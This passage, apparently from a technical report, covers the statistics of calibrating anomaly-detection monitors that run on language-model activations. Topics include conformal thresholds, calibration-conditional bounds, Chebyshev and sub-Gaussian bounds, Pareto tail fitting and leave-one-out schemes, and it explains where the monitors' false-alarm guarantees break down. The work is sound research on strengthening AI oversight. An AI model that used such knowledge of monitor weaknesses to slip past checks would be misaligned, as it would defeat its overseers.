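Dimension also affects how the developer divides the trusted examples between fitting and calibration. With 300 examples and a target false alarm rate of 1%, the marginal guarantee requires at least 99 for calibration, which leaves 201 for fitting. The calibration-conditional guarantee at 95% confidence requires 299, which leaves one example for fitting a detector in 4,096 dimensions. Leave-one-out methods use each example for both fitting and calibration, but their guarantees are weaker.

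The fitting examples can come from outside the trusted source, because the rank argument only requires that the score be fixed before calibration. A developer can therefore estimate the covariance matrix from plentiful public text and save the trusted cases for calibration. The score may be worse if the public text is unlike the real traffic, but the false-alarm guarantee still holds.

### What an average guarantee leaves open

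The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). With 50 calibration cases this is 1/51, or about 2%, so the rule p ≤ 1% never raises an alarm. A 1% target needs at least 99 cases unless the monitor randomizes its alarms. With 50 cases, it can raise an alarm with probability 0.51 whenever a new score exceeds every calibration score, which makes the overall rate exactly 1%. But few operators would want a monitor that randomly ignores about half of the most extreme cases.

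A more serious limitation is that the guarantee's probability is taken over random draws of the calibration set as well as the new case. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe a company that buys one expensive set of clean examples and builds a detector on it. The marginal guarantee implies that such detectors behave well on average across companies with different datasets, but this company has only one dataset. If its calibration scores happen to be low, the threshold will be too low for every case it monitors.

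### A bound for the calibration set in hand

Let uᵢ be the true false-alarm rate of a threshold placed at the calibration score sᵢ. If the calibration cases are independent and the scores have a continuous distribution, the uᵢ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Placing the threshold at the r-th largest score makes the true false-alarm rate equal to the r-th smallest of n uniform numbers. That quantity has a known distribution:

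false-alarm rate ~ Beta(r, n − r + 1).

Its mean is r/(n + 1), the marginal figure. To find the probability of a bad calibration set, note that the true rate exceeds α exactly when fewer than r calibration cases fall among the top α of the normal distribution. Therefore

P(rate > α) = P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ r − 1).

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, derived the guarantee in this binomial form. If the scores can tie, the right-hand side is still an upper bound. For n = 100 it gives:

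| Threshold | Average false-alarm rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% | Upper bound on the true rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest score | 1.0% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| Second-largest | 2.0% | 3.7% | 4.7% |
| Third-largest | 3.0% | 11.8% | 6.2% |
| Fifth-largest | 5.0% | 43.6% | 8.9% |

The fifth-largest score is the right threshold for a marginal guarantee of 5%. However, the true false-alarm rate will be above 5% for 44% of calibration sets, and the operator can be 95% confident only that it is below 8.9%. To certify a 5% rate with 95% confidence, the operator has to use the second-largest score. The average false-alarm rate is then 2%, and the monitor misses some anomalies that the fifth-largest score would have caught.

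The relative error in the false-alarm rate is roughly 1/√r, where r is the number of calibration scores at or above the threshold. The error depends more on r than on n, so low targets stay uncertain even with a lot of data. Bates and colleagues note that with 1,600 calibration cases and a target of 1%, the true rate could still be above 1.5%. By the formula, the chance of that is about 3%.

Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked the Beta law on about 530,000 photographs of house numbers. They split the photographs into 53 calibration sets of 10,000, used each set to choose a threshold with a target false-alarm rate of 10%, and measured the actual rate on all the other images. The 53 rates varied as the theory predicts. Because all the images came from one collection, the experiment confirms the law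 for calibration and test data from the same source but doesn't test it on changing traffic.

Deng's calibration sets were closer in size to what monitors have. With 150 normal images, a target of 10% and 95% confidence, the rule selects the ninth-largest score, which should give an average rate of 9/151, or 6%. On one dataset of factory images, the average rates for nine combinations of detector and image type were between 4.8% and 6.8%. On a second dataset, two detectors with three data splits each gave six rates, one of which was 12.3%. The guarantee allows a rate above 10% for about 3% of calibration sets, so one excess among six is not strong evidence against it. But 12.3% is well over the limit, and Deng notes that the images might not be fully independent.

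The choice of split affected detection far more than ranking. For Deng's best combination, the AUROC varied by about 0.006 across three splits, while the share of small defects detected ranged from 46% to 88%.

### How many cases a target requires

The most cautious finite threshold is the largest calibration score. The true rate then exceeds α only if all n calibration cases fall outside the top α, which has probability (1 − α)ⁿ. For confidence 1 − δ this must be at most δ, so

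n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

For 95% confidence and small α, this is roughly 3/α.

| Target false-alarm rate | Cases needed, marginal guarantee | Cases needed, 95% confidence | Average rate with that many cases and the largest score as threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 3.3% |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 1.7% |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 0.33% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 0.033% |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 | 0.003% |

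The last column shows the drawback of using the minimum number of calibration cases. An operator with 299 cases can certify a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, but only with a threshold whose average rate is a third of that. With about 900 cases, they could set the threshold at the fifth-largest score, which gives an average rate of about 0.55%, and detect more anomalies while still certifying the 1% limit.

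If n is below the minimum, no finite threshold qualifies and the procedure should abstain. With 150 normal images, Deng marks targets of 1% and below as "unsupported", because even a threshold at the largest score gives only 78% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 1%. The lowest rate that n cases can certify is 1 − δ^(1/n), which for 95% confidence is 2.0% with 150 cases and 5.8% with 50. An operator who needs a lower rate can collect more cases, accept less confidence, or make an assumption about the tail of the score distribution. An infinite threshold also satisfies the guarantee because it never raises an alarm, but software that sets one without telling the operator has in effect switched the monitor off.

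A detector can also abstain on single cases. *PAC-Wrap* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2022) adds a second threshold, set by the same binomial rule on labelled anomalies, that limits the share of anomalies the detector misses. If normal and anomalous scores overlap too much, some scores are too low for a trustworthy alarm but too high to dismiss, and the detector declines to classify them. The anomalies require the same sample sizes as the normal data, so limiting misses to 10% with 95% confidence takes at least 29 labelled anomalies. The limit covers only the kinds of anomaly that the labelled examples represent.

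An overall rate can also hide large differences between groups. Vovk gives the example of a 5% error rate that consists of 10% for men and 0% for women. A language-model monitor might likewise raise few false alarms on ordinary chat and many on computer code. Vovk proposes calibrating each category separately, but each category then needs its own minimum amount of calibration data. With 300 trusted conversations split equally among six categories, the operator cannot certify a rate below 5.8% in any of them.

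These sample sizes predate neural networks. In 1941, Samuel Wilks published a paper on how many observations are needed to set tolerance limits, which are computed from a sample and contain, with stated confidence, at least a stated share of the population. A threshold placed by rank is a one-sided tolerance limit on the score. *Cross-conformal predictors* (2012) describes both guarantees in terms of tolerance regions. A marginal threshold gives an "expectation" tolerance region, which contains the stated share of cases on average, and a calibration-conditional threshold gives an ordinary tolerance region.

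### Bounds for every threshold at once

The binomial bound applies to one target chosen in advance. If an operator sees how many known anomalies a 5% threshold misses and then moves to 7%, the target depends on the data and the guarantee no longer holds. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) points out this problem and proposes a confidence band for the whole distribution of scores, which stays valid whichever threshold the operator chooses.

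The best-known band is the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz band. In its one-sided form, with confidence 1 − δ, the true false-alarm rate at every threshold is at most the observed rate on the calibration set plus

√(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

For n = 100 and 95% confidence, this adds 12.2 percentage points. A threshold that no calibration case exceeds gets a bound of 12.2%, compared with 3.0% from the binomial calculation. Certifying a bound of 1% this way would take about 15,000 cases instead of 299. Vovk obtains the same margin for a single threshold from a general inequality and calls it "somewhat crude". The margin is the same at every threshold, so it is reasonable near the middle of the distribution, where the observed rate fluctuates that much, but far too wide in the tail, where alarm thresholds lie.

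Bates and colleagues construct bands that are narrow in the tail. They choose limits b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ such that, with probability 1 − δ, the i-th smallest of n uniform random numbers is below bᵢ for every i at once. They replace the p-value i/(n + 1) with bᵢ. One version takes the limits from a generalised form of Simes' inequality, a result from multiple testing. With 1,000 calibration cases and 90% confidence, this version raises the smallest p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046 and a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038. The constant-width band would raise the smallest p-value to about 0.035.

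With small samples, the freedom to choose a threshold afterwards still weakens the guarantee considerably. For n = 100 and 95% confidence, the smallest corrected p-value is 5.8%, so the operator can't certify a 5% false-alarm rate. If they had fixed that target in advance, they could have certified it by using the second-largest score as the threshold.

The same correction applies to published benchmark results, since researchers measure false-alarm rates on finite test sets. Novello and colleagues replaced the observed rates in the ROC curve with upper bounds that hold with 99% confidence, then recomputed the area under the curve (AUROC). On the OpenOOD collection of image benchmarks, this typically lowered the AUROC by one to two percentage points. In one test on small photographs, the AUROC of Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour score fell from 90.7% to 89.7%. Competing methods often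 differ by less than that, but the correction lowers their AUROCs by similar amounts, so it casts more doubt on the absolute figures than on the ranking. The corrections were larger and more variable on ADBench, a second collection whose test sets are usually much smaller.

### Many alarms from one calibration set

A monitor computes thousands of p-values from one calibration set, so they are not independent. If the set happens to contain too few high scores, every new case looks more unusual than it is. Bates and colleagues show that the p-values of any two normal cases have a seemingly negligible correlation of exactly 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of calibration scores.

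P-values computed from the same calibration set are slightly correlated, which matters when someone combines many of them. For example, an operator might want to know whether a user's conversations are unusual as a group, even if none of them would raise an alarm alone. Fisher's combination test, a standard tool for this, adds up −2 log p over m cases and compares the sum with a chi-squared distribution with 2m degrees of freedom, which is correct if the p-values are independent. With a shared calibration set of n scores, the small correlations accumulate over all the pairs and multiply the variance of the sum by about 1 + m/n.

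With three test cases for every calibration case, the variance is four times what the test assumes, so the standard deviation is twice as large. A threshold meant to be 1.64 standard deviations above the mean is only 0.82 above it, and the test rejects a normal batch 20.5% of the time instead of 5%. The 20.5% is an average over calibration sets in the limit of large samples. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the error rate is at least 71.7%. As the number of test cases per calibration case grows, the average error rate approaches 50%.

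One remedy from Bates and colleagues is to rescale Fisher's sum to allow for the extra variance. Another is to use the corrected p-values bᵢ. The p-values of separate new cases are independent once the calibration set is fixed. If the corrected p-values are also valid for that set, any method designed for independent p-values works on them.

Some methods, such as the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, need no correction to control errors on average over calibration sets. This procedure uses a batch of p-values to decide which cases to report, while keeping the expected share of false reports below a limit. Bates and colleagues prove that it still does this when the p-values share a calibration set, because their dependence is always positive. But for a particular calibration set, the expected share can exceed the limit. They tested this with a variant of the procedure on benchmark datasets with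 6 to 40 features and a limit of 20%. On credit-card fraud, correcting the p-values lowered the 90th percentile of the false share over calibration sets from 22.8% to 20.2%, and the average detection rate from 68% to 61%. On handwritten digits, with about 1,100 calibration cases, the correction lowered the detection rate from 42% to 10%.

The smallest possible p-value limits the procedure too. In the earlier example of ten anomalies a day among a million normal cases, the procedure would still need about 100,000 calibration cases for half of its reports to be real anomalies.

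### Choosing the layer or detector

All of these guarantees require the developer to choose the score without looking at the calibration set. In practice, a developer might fit a detector at each of a model's 32 layers, set all 32 thresholds with the same calibration cases, and keep the layer that catches the most known anomalies. A lower threshold catches more anomalies, but a layer's threshold can be low because its calibration scores happened to fall short of the true tail. This selection therefore favours layers whose thresholds are too low, so the false-alarm rate on new cases will tend to be higher than intended.

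Liang, Zhu and Barber (2024), in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, measured this effect for prediction intervals, choosing the model with the narrowest intervals and counting an error whenever a value fell outside its interval. In simulations with 100 calibration points and a target error rate of 10%, choosing among 50 models raised the rate to about 15%. Choosing among 200 models with only 50 points raised it to about 20%. The effect was milder on real protein data, where choosing among 400 models with 500 points gave an error rate of 12%. Neighbouring layers of a network probably give similar scores, which leaves less room for one layer to look better by chance, but it is impossible to know how much less without further data.

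A simple correction is to make the bound hold for all 32 layers at once. If each may fail with probability 0.05/32, the chance that any of them fails is at most 5%, however the layers are related. The minimum sample size becomes log(0.05/32)/log(1 − α):

| Target | One layer fixed in advance | Best of 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 62 |
| 5% | 59 | 126 |
| 1% | 299 | 643 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,459 |

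The number of cases required only about doubles, because it grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. With 300 cases, the developer could certify 2.1% instead of 1%. By contrast, the analogous correction to the marginal guarantee divides the target itself by 32, so a 1% threshold would need 3,199 cases instead of 99.

Every setting that the developer tunes on the calibration set, such as the amount of shrinkage, the number of neighbours or the rule for combining tokens, increases the number of candidates. Trying ten combinations of settings at each of 32 layers gives 320 candidates, which raises the minimum number of calibration examples for a 1% false alarm rate to 873.

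Making these choices on other data, such as the fitting set and the known anomalies, avoids the need for a correction. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) extends this to rules that pick a different score for each new input, as long as the rule doesn't depend on the calibration data. A developer with no other data can split the calibration set, using one part to make the choices and the other to set the threshold. In simulations by Liang and colleagues, splitting the set in half restored the intended error rate but gave wider intervals.

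Their own method avoids the split by including the new case in the selection. A monitor would have to choose the layer again for each new case, using a rule that treats that case exactly like the calibration cases, so the rank argument would hold. This restores only the marginal guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when the score is recomputed with each new case, a calibration-conditional guarantee is impossible without further assumptions. They construct a score that has a marginal error rate of at most α but, for nearly a fraction α of calibration sets, errs on almost every new case.

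### Exchangeable or independent

The marginal guarantee requires only exchangeability, but the Beta law and the sample sizes for 95% confidence require independent cases from one distribution. For example, if an engineer shuffles a log of 101 conversations with distinct scores, calibrates on the first 100 and tests the last, the 101 are exchangeable, so the last exceeds the fifth-largest calibration score with probability 5/101. But the log and the calibration set together determine which conversation is left. Given both, the probability of a false alarm is either 0 or 1, and the 8.9% bound does not apply to it.

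Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that, in general, the high-confidence bound works because the ranked scores of a large independent sample settle near their true positions in the distribution, which scores that are only exchangeable need not do. Bates and colleagues also assume independence for their corrected p-values.

In practice, the usual problem is that the calibration set contains fewer independent cases than it appears to. If 300 calibration conversations are near-copies of 30 templates, and future conversations will follow other templates, the effective n is closer to 30. The lowest rate the operator can certify is then about 9.5%, instead of 1%. The marginal guarantee also fails, because a conversation from a new template isn't interchangeable with the near-copies in the calibration set. Setting the threshold at the largest calibration score would give an average false-alarm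 rate of about 1/31, or 3.2%, instead of the 1/301 calculated for 300 independent cases. Tokens from one conversation and repeated runs of one task cause the same problem.

The cases are also not exchangeable if the traffic changes after calibration. Giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new traffic can restore the marginal guarantee, but only if the operator knows how the distribution has changed.

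## Theory: worst-case bounds and tail models for rates the sample cannot reach

A threshold set at the highest of n calibration scores has an average false-alarm rate of about 1/(n + 1), so ranking a few hundred scores cannot certify a rate of 0.1%. An operator who wants that rate can assume very little about the activations and accept a threshold so high that the monitor misses most anomalies. The operator can also assume a shape for the tail of the score distribution and extrapolate, which gives a usable threshold but no guarantee.

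### Chebyshev's inequality in d dimensions

The worst-case bound starts from Markov's inequality. If a quantity is never negative and averages m, it can reach t or more in at most a fraction m/t of cases, since otherwise those cases alone would push the average above m.

With the true mean and covariance, the squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of d squared standardised numbers, so it averages exactly d for any distribution. Therefore

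P(s(x) ≥ t) ≤ d/t.

Navarro (2013) derives the bound this way in *A simple proof for the multivariate Chebyshev inequality*. To keep the false-alarm rate at α, the operator sets t = d/α.

For d = 4,096 and a rate of 1%, the Chebyshev threshold on squared distance is 409,600. If the activations were Gaussian, a threshold of about 4,310 would be enough. For a rate of 0.1%, the thresholds are 4,096,000 and about 4,380. A typical normal activation lies 64 units of normal spread from the mean, while at the 1% rate the Gaussian threshold is about 66 units away and the Chebyshev threshold is 640.

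This threshold cannot be lowered without further assumptions, because the bound would hold with equality if 99% of activations sat exactly at the mean and the other 1% at a squared distance of 409,600. Real networks are unlikely to behave like that, so the actual false-alarm rate is usually far below the bound. In Navarro's two-dimensional example, a threshold of 8 gives up to 25% false alarms in the worst case but 1.8% for Gaussian data.

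### When the mean and covariance are estimates

Stellato, Van Parys and Goulart (2015), in *Multivariate Chebyshev Inequality with Estimated Mean and Variance*, proved a version for a mean and covariance computed from n fitting examples. It requires only independent draws from one distribution and an invertible sample covariance:

P(T² ≥ t) ≤ (1/(n + 1)) · ⌊d(n + 1)(n² − 1 + nt) / (n²t)⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The proof is a relative of the rank argument. If we standardise the n fitting points and the new point together, their squared lengths add up to d(n + 1). At most d(n + 1)/k of them can then have a squared length of k or more, and the new point is as likely as any other to be one of those.

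As n grows, the bound approaches d/t, but if n is fixed, it falls only to d/(n + 1) as t grows. Like the fitting scores earlier, the squared lengths in the joint standardisation have a cap, here n. Up to d points, each far out along its own axis, can be close to that cap at once, and the argument doesn't rule out that the new point is one of them.

The bound is therefore uninformative unless the samples far outnumber the dimensions. With d = 100 and n = 200, it never falls below 49.8%, however high the threshold. Raising n to 10,000 brings it just below 1%, but only at a threshold of about a million. For Gaussian data, the F distribution gives a threshold of 137 for the same rate. For d = 4,096, guaranteeing a 1% rate requires at least 409,599 fitting examples. With only 300, the sample covariance matrix has no inverse, so the theorem does not apply.

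### Bounding the score alone

Applying Chebyshev's inequality to the one-dimensional score gives a bound that does not depend on the dimension of the activations. In its one-sided form, at most 1/(1 + k²) of cases lie k or more standard deviations above the mean. *Learning Representations of Ultrahigh-dimensional Data for Random Distance-based Outlier Detection* (2018) uses this form to pick likely outliers from a list of scores without assuming a distribution. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 1% requires k = 9.9, and 0.1% requires k = 31.6, compared with 2.3 and 3.1 if the scores were Gaussian.

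This bound gives a much lower threshold in high dimensions because it accounts for how tightly the scores cluster, which the d-dimensional bound ignores. For Gaussian activations with d = 4,096, the score has a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of 90.5, so the 1% threshold falls from 409,600 to about 5,000.

However, the operator has to estimate the mean and standard deviation from calibration scores. Stellato and colleagues quote a one-dimensional bound that allows for this, published by Saw and colleagues in 1984. Raising the threshold cannot lower this bound below 1/(n + 1), which is also the rank method's limit.

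No rule that turns 300 calibration scores into a finite threshold can guarantee an average false-alarm rate of 0.1% for every possible distribution, so a sharper inequality would not help much. Suppose that one normal case in 301 belongs to a rare type whose scores lie above any threshold the rule would set without having seen that type. The calibration set misses the type entirely 37% of the time, and the monitor then raises a false alarm on every case of that type. The average false-alarm rate is therefore at least 37% of 1/301, or about 0.12%. To guarantee 0.1% from 300 scores, the operator has to assume something about the tail.

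### What a sub-Gaussian assumption buys

One such assumption is that the tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's in any direction. Formally, a standardised activation x with mean zero is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if, for every vector a,

E[exp(aᵀx)] ≤ exp(σ²‖a‖²/2).

The coordinates don't have to be independent. Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2011), in *A tail inequality for quadratic forms of subgaussian random vectors*, proved that the squared length of x then exceeds

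σ²(d + 2√(d ln(1/α)) + 2 ln(1/α))

with probability at most α. With σ = 1 and d = 4,096, this gives 4,380 for a 1% rate, only 70 above the Gaussian threshold.

The next table compares the four assumptions for d = 4,096 when the mean and covariance are known. The last column shows how many standard deviations an otherwise ordinary Gaussian activation must shift for the monitor to detect it half the time.

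| Assumption | Threshold for 1% | Threshold for 0.1% | Shift detected half the time at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite covariance | 409,600 | 4,096,000 | 637 |
| Score has standard deviation 90.5 | 4,997 | 6,957 | 30 |
| Sub-Gaussian, σ = 1 | 4,380 | 4,446 | 17 |
| Gaussian | 4,310 | 4,381 | 15 |

The threshold is proportional to σ², which is a weakness because σ² is at least 1 for standardised data but can be much larger. Suppose half of normal activations are Gaussian with variance 0.5 in every direction and the other half are Gaussian with variance 1.5. The overall variance is 1, but σ² has to be 1.5, which raises the 1% threshold to about 6,570. An operator who assumed σ = 1 would get alarms on half of all normal activations.

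That example would show up in any calibration set. In general, though, the bound set by σ must hold in every direction and arbitrarily far into the tail, so no sample can confirm it. *Concentration Inequalities for Statistical Inference* (2020) warns that σ may be large enough to make the bounds loose. No finite σ exists for heavier-tailed features, such as the Laplace-distributed numbers from earlier.

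### Fitting the tail

Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large values, takes a less demanding route. It leaves the bulk of the distribution alone and models only the scores above a high level u. For most familiar distributions, the excess y = s − u approximately follows a generalized Pareto law when u is high enough:

P(S > u + y | S > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ).

The scale β measures how far scores above u typically exceed it, and the shape ξ describes how quickly the tail thins out. If ξ is positive, the tail falls off like a power of y, and very large scores continue to occur. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−y/β), an exponential tail. If ξ is negative, scores can't exceed u + β/|ξ|.

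To fit the law, the operator chooses u, often the 90th or 95th percentile of the calibration scores, and keeps the k excesses above it. Maximum likelihood then picks the ξ and β that maximise

−k ln β − (1 + 1/ξ) Σᵢ ln(1 + ξyᵢ/β),

which a computer has to do numerically. If the operator fixes ξ at zero, the best β is simply the average excess.

A share k/n of the scores lies above u, so the false-alarm rate at a threshold t is about (k/n)(1 + ξ(t − u)/β)^(−1/ξ). Setting this equal to α and solving for t gives

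t = u + (β/ξ)[(k/(nα))^ξ − 1],

or u + β ln(k/(nα)) when ξ is zero. *A Statistical-AI Framework for Detecting Transient Flares* (2026) uses the same formula to find flaring quasars, and Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, use it where a conformal threshold would be infinite.

### How far the shape parameter moves the threshold

Suppose an operator has 500 calibration scores, of which 50 exceed u = 100, and the fit gives β = 10 and ξ = 0.1. For a 0.1% rate, k/(nα) is 100, so the threshold is 158.5.

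The standard error of ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√k, or 0.16, so a 95% interval for ξ runs from about −0.2 to 0.4. A larger ξ fits the same 50 excesses best with a smaller scale β, which partly offsets the effect of the heavier tail. The table accounts for this approximately.

| True shape ξ | Scale β that fits about as well | Correct threshold for 0.1% | Actual false-alarm rate at 158.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
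| −0.2 | 13 | 139 | 0.0001% |
| 0 | 11 | 151 | 0.05% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 158.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 9.1 | 169 | 0.16% |
| 0.4 | 7.5 | 200 | 0.29% |

Even though the example assumes that the Pareto law is exactly right, the data are compatible with both a false-alarm rate three times the target and a rate of almost zero.

Pasche and colleagues propose replacing the best-fitting threshold with an upper confidence limit. For a 0.1% target, they would estimate the score that 0.05% of normal cases exceed and use the 99.95% upper confidence limit of that estimate as the threshold. A false alarm can then occur only if the limit came out too low or the new score is among the top 0.05% of normal scores, and these two probabilities add up to at most 0.1%. A rough calculation suggests that this would more than double the threshold in the example above.

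They tested this on simulated data with 1,000 to 10,000 calibration scores and target rates from 0.1% down to 0.001%. With small calibration sets and very low targets, the best-fitting threshold let through more errors than intended. They recommend a limit based on the profile likelihood, which takes into account every shape and scale that fits the excesses nearly as well as the best fit. This limit kept the average error rate within the target in nearly every scenario, and often far below it. But with 1,000 scores (50 excesses) and the 0.001% target, the calculation had numerical problems in 85% of repetitions.

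Another way to reduce the uncertainty is to fix the Pareto shape parameter ξ at zero. Pugh, Fosdick and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity*, did this for antibody tests, where developers may have only 50 to 200 samples known to be negative. In simulations with a false-positive target of 0.5%, the Pareto cutoff had the least bias, and cutoffs from a fitted normal distribution were considerably off. For a 5% target, setting the cutoff by counting samples was good enough.

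Fixing the shape ξ reduces random error but introduces a systematic error that grows with the distance of the extrapolation. Suppose the operator assumes ξ is zero when it is really 0.2, and sets u at the 90th percentile. With a target rate of 0.5%, the actual rate is about 0.6%, which hardly matters. With a target of 0.1%, it is 0.22%, and more data at the same u would not reduce this error.

A higher cutoff can also miss many more positives. On one of the real antibody tests, Pugh and colleagues' Pareto cutoff caught 27% of positive samples and cleared 99.3% of negative ones, while a lognormal cutoff caught 63% and cleared 97.8%. *Bounded AUKS* (2026) reports a similarly large drop in detection for image anomaly detectors on photographs of pills and circuit boards when the target rate becomes very small.

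### Where the approximation fails

The theorem behind the Pareto law is asymptotic, so it shows that the approximation error vanishes as u approaches the top of the distribution but doesn't give the size of the error at the 90th percentile. The usual theory of the estimates also assumes that the number of excesses grows while their share of the sample shrinks to zero. An operator with 500 scores can't have both many excesses and a small share, because raising u to the 98th percentile leaves only ten excesses.

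Some distributions reach the Pareto shape very slowly. In *Extreme Binary Classification*, Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen (2026) give the lognormal as an example that doesn't converge as fast as their theorem requires. They also expect trouble when the data have several separate clusters.

Clusters are a particular worry for a monitor on a language model. Suppose 0.3% of normal conversations contain some unusual format that scores far above the rest. A calibration set of 500 conversations has a 22% chance of including none of them. The 50 excesses then all come from ordinary conversations and may fit a Pareto law well, but the extrapolated threshold will probably lie below the unusual format's scores. The false-alarm rate would then be at least 0.3%, and nothing in the calibration data would show it.

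When excesses are dependent, their number overstates how much information they carry about the tail. If 50 high token scores come from five conversations, they carry little more information than five independent excesses, and the standard error above is far too small. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos, 2026) recommends declustering, which usually means keeping only the highest score from each run of neighbouring excesses. Scores are already declustered if the monitor assigns one to each independent conversation.

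There is no agreed minimum number of excesses. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) requires 30 and fits only the top 2% of scores, so it requires about 1,500 scores in total. In the 500-score example, 30 excesses would give ξ a standard error of 0.2.

Analysts can check a fit by varying u. Above a suitable value, the estimated shape should stay roughly constant, and the average excess over u should change linearly with u. The quasar study refitted its model with u from the 90th to the 98th percentile and found that the resulting threshold hardly moved. With 9,104 objects, it had about 180 excesses even at the 98th percentile, and its 1% target lay well within the data. A sample of 300 scores would leave only six excesses at that percentile.

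The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks goodness of fit by measuring the largest gap between the observed and predicted distributions. Spotorno and colleagues warn against applying it naively to the scores used to fit the curve, because the curve has already adapted to them and the standard test passes too easily. They would also evaluate the chosen threshold once on untouched data. For a 0.1% rate, however, that check needs about 3,000 normal cases, which is enough to set the threshold by rank instead of from the fitted curve.

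### Target rates and achieved rates

*Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (Asadi, 2026) compared target and achieved false-alarm rates on seven public datasets. The detector is a mixture of Gaussians fitted to 60% of the normal data, and it gives higher scores to points that are less likely under the mixture. Asadi fitted the Pareto tail to the scores of the same points and measured false alarms on the remaining normal data, averaging over five random splits.

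| Dataset | Dimension | Achieved at a 1% target | Achieved at a 0.1% target | Anomalies detected at the 0.1% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDD-http | 3 | 0.96% | 0.01% | 100% |
| KDD-smtp | 3 | 1.06% | 0.07% | 67% |
| Mammography | 6 | 1.08% | 0.16% | 20% |
| Shuttle | 9 | 1.14% | 0.09% | 96% |
| Pendigits | 16 | 1.12% | 0.16% | 1% |
| Satellite | 36 | 1.78% | 0.38% | 51% |
| Optdigits | 64 | 4.13% | 1.21% | 1% |

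Up to 16 dimensions, the achieved false alarm rates are close to the 1% target and mostly close to the 0.1% target. On the 64-dimensional digits, the monitor's false alarm rate is twelve times the 0.1% target, and it flags anomalies at about the same rate as normal cases.

Asadi blames the density model, which gets worse as the dimension rises. Fitting the Pareto tail to training scores probably contributes too. The points used to fit the density model score lower than new ones, especially in high dimensions, so the tail will start too low even if its shape is right. Scores from a separate calibration set would remove that error, but the experiment can't show how many of the excess false alarms would remain.

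The table also provides little evidence about true extrapolation. The smallest training sets have about 3,000 points, so about three points in each should exceed the correct 0.1% threshold. Asadi did not test rates below one divided by the number of training points, which an operator with a few hundred cases would want.

### An operating point or a certificate

Spotorno and colleagues, who write about safety monitoring for machines such as vehicles, call a threshold from a Pareto fit "a fitted operating point, not a certified false-alarm guarantee". The spacecraft study describes its own target similarly. If a safety case quotes a false-alarm rate of 0.1% because its writers entered 0.001 in the formula, it has evidence for the fit but no evidence that the detector achieves that rate.

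Gruffaz and colleagues defend the practice for classifiers that must almost never miss a member of a protected class. If that class is normal traffic, a miss is a false alarm. They argue that when the target miss rate is below 1/n, where n is the number of examples, rank methods become vacuous and stronger assumptions are needed. They set the threshold above the highest observed score, by a margin based on the spread of the top √n scores. With 100 examples, the margin is about three times the average excess of the top ten.

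They concede that their theorem's assumptions are difficult, and sometimes impossible, to verify, and they treat the theorem as motivation for the method. They also assume that the tail is not heavy, since a heavy tail could require a margin too large to be useful. Their method compared well with competing methods on real data, but the largest protected class had 492 members, too few to measure a rate far below one in 500.

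The reply is correct about the alternatives, but having no better option doesn't make the extrapolated rate more certain. An operator can still guarantee a false-alarm rate for such a threshold, but it will be higher than the target. If the threshold is at or above the highest of 500 independent calibration scores, the rank argument limits the false-alarm rate to 0.6% with 95% confidence, whatever the shape of the tail. The operator can then report 0.6% as the certified limit and 0.1% as the model's estimate.

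## Experiments with small calibration sets on benchmarks and frozen vision networks

Splitting the trusted examples is a problem when there are few of them, because each one can help either fit the score or set the threshold, but not both. Leave-one-out, cross-conformal and bootstrap schemes use every example for both purposes. These schemes weaken or lose the false-alarm guarantee, but error rates in published tests mostly stayed near the target when calibration and test data came from the same source. When the test images changed, a threshold set for a 20% false-alarm rate produced rates of up to 34%.

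### Using every example twice

Leave-one-out calibration with n trusted examples has four steps:

1. For each example xᵢ, fit the score to the other n − 1 examples. Call the result s₋ᵢ.
2. Compute the calibration score cᵢ = s₋ᵢ(xᵢ), so that each example gets its score from a fit that excluded it.
3. Fit a final score s to all n examples and compute s(x) for the new case.
4. Raise an alarm if (1 + number of cᵢ ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1) is at most α.

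With 300 examples, every fit uses at least 299 of them and the smallest possible p-value is 1/301. An even split would fit on 150, and its smallest possible p-value would be 1/151.

The exact rank argument no longer applies, because the calibration scores come from fits to n − 1 examples and the new score comes from a fit to n. One example usually changes the scores little, but it can change them a lot when n is close to the dimension. For example, with Gaussian activations that have variance 1 in each of 100 directions and a Mahalanobis score that uses the pseudoinverse, new normal points score about 3,100 on average after a fit to 97 examples and about 4,750 after a fit to 98. An operator with 98 examples would therefore compare new cases with calibration scores that are much too low.

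The paired version, marked with a plus sign in the literature, avoids this mismatch by dropping the final fit and comparing xᵢ with x under the same fit s₋ᵢ. This requires keeping all n fits and running each on every new case. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2024) define these schemes for anomaly detection in *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* and claim no finite-sample guarantee for any of them.

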